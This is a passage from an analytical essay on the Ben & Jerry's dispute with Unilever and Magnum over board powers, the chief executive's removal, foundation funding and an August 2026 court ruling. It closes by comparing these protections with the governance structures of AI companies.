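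Unilever denied censorship. Its lawyers called the statements partisan, according to the directors' brief, and the charter's mission statement does use the word "nonpartisan". The directors answered that the company had criticized administrations of both parties. In 2018, under Unilever's ownership, it had launched a flavor called Pecan Resist to oppose Trump's policies. This is good evidence that both sides had understood the mission to include such criticism.

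Unilever had an advantage because it controlled operations. The board could stop the chief executive from approving an advertisement, but the 2000 agreement gave it no power to make staff publish one. The directors argued that the 2022 settlement had filled this gap by confirming their authority over public statements on the mission. They still needed managers who would publish over Unilever's objection.

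### The removal of the chief executive

On 3 March 2025, Unilever told the directors that it intended to replace the chief executive, Dave Stever, within days. Stever had worked at Ben & Jerry's for more than 30 years, starting as a tour guide. *Unilever hit 'new levels of oppressiveness,' Ben & Jerry's claims* (Prakash, 2025) reported the directors' claim that Unilever removed him for supporting the company's activism. The directors quoted a performance review that criticized him for having "repeatedly acquiesced" to the board.

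Unilever said Stever had resigned voluntarily. It also argued that it had tried to consult the directors but they had refused to take part. The directors said Unilever had made its decision before their advisory committee existed, given them four days to respond, and withheld documents they needed.

If the directors are right, Unilever broke its promise to consult them in good faith. But Unilever didn't need their consent, so it could have followed the procedure and still replaced Stever. The board neither blocked nor noticeably delayed his departure. Losing him also weakened its other powers, because his successor would know what had happened to a chief executive who cooperated with the board.

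### The foundation's money

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that supports grassroots groups, had received more than $68 million from the company over 24 years. The merger agreement guaranteed contributions for ten years. After that, they could stop if the foundation's activities were no longer "reasonably acceptable" to Unilever.

Unilever began its first audit of the foundation in 2025 and withheld most of a payment due that May. The audit found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls, according to *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026). The directors said the audit had found no wrongdoing and that Unilever would not show them the report. They also accused Unilever of threatening future funding unless Mittal, a trustee, left the foundation.

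Harvey (2026) reported in July, in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, that Magnum described itself as "firmly committed" to funding the foundation. But that month the foundation had to leave its office. It will suspend operations on 31 December 2026 unless it wins in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). In this dispute the owner relied on its control of money, helped by a funding promise that had become conditional in 2010.

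### How Magnum disqualified the directors

Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum on 6 December 2025, keeping a 19.9% stake. Magnum had told investors that the spin-off would not change Ben & Jerry's governance. Within ten days it adopted new bylaws and eligibility rules, including a nine-year limit on directors' terms that counted years already served. It removed Mittal at once and told two other independent directors, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson, to leave by the end of the year. The remaining directors had to sign a new code of conduct.

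Magnum also kept Chris Miller, Ben & Jerry's former head of social mission, off the board after the independent directors nominated him. Ter Kulve, by then Magnum's chief executive, first called Miller's appointment "excellent news". Days later, Magnum said that Miller did not qualify under the new bylaws. It also changed the rules so that the board could meet without any independent director present.

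Both sides accepted that the independent directors had not requested any removals. Magnum argued that it had validly amended the bylaws and that disqualifying directors under them was different from removing them. It added that the rules reflected existing requirements and that the directors had given up their right to object by accepting earlier bylaws.

The directors replied that a disqualification which ends someone's term is a removal, and that most of those who lost their seats had served less than nine years. The merger agreement defines an "Ineligible Director", but only as a member of the board in 2000 who acted against the sale. Magnum has a better case for a code of conduct, because the agreement required directors to follow Unilever's. Overall the directors have the stronger reading, because the promise not to remove them would give them little protection if the owner could invent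 a qualification they failed to meet.

To change the promise itself, Magnum would have needed the signatures of the directors entitled to enforce it. It changed the bylaws instead.

Magnum also accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behavior, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She has sued Magnum and Unilever for defamation, saying they tried to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights. Misconduct could justify removing a chair, but Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) cites the merger agreement, which left that decision to the other independent directors.

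### The August 2026 ruling

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that he read the merger agreement as giving neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf.

The directors had argued that they must have the right to sue for Ben & Jerry's because the agreement made them "custodians" of the brand. Otherwise, they said, only Unilever or a chief executive it had chosen could bring a case for the company, so Unilever would in effect have to sue itself. The owners relied on the agreement's limits on who could enforce it, and Castel accepted their reading. The directors' point about the consequences is still strong, because no one independent can now enforce the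 company's most important promises on its mission.

Judge Castel let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments under the 2022 settlement, including $2 million for Palestinian almond farmers. He replaced Unilever with Magnum as the main defendant. He did not decide whether Magnum had disqualified the directors lawfully.

Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, describes the directors' experience in areas such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech. They would fill three of the seven independent seats in the 2000 agreement. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, reports that Cohen objected that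 the company had added them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the agreement. If the former directors win their challenge, the court may have to decide who is entitled to the seats.

The company still engages in activism. It ran a "Defend Democracy" fundraiser in its shops from late September (Ben & Jerry's, 2026), and Magnum calls the brand a "bold voice for social justice". But the board's powers mattered most when the owner disliked a position, and a campaign that Magnum is happy to support does not show what would happen if Magnum disliked one.

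### A contract compared with a special share

Ben & Jerry's directors had more protection than DeepMind's founders, who had no independent body to enforce Google's promises to them. The directors could enforce some of their rights in court, and doing so cost Unilever money and brought it years of bad publicity. However, the second lawsuit took 21 months to reach a ruling on which claims could proceed, and a board trying to stop the release of an AI model would need an answer within days.

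The directors' main weakness was having no shareholder votes. Anthropic's trust elects directors with its own share, while Ben & Jerry's independent directors could only name candidates and rely on the owner to elect them. When Magnum refused to seat Miller, they had to go to court. A special share with the right to fill the seven seats would have let them elect him. It would not have stopped the 2022 sale or saved Stever's job unless it also carried a veto over those decisions.

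The Ben & Jerry's case is weaker evidence about vetoes over a purpose clause. Neither owner is known to have proposed changing the mission statement, and the charter already allowed any lawful business. The disputes were about what the company sold and said, who ran it and where its money went. A veto limited to the charter's wording would not have covered any of them.
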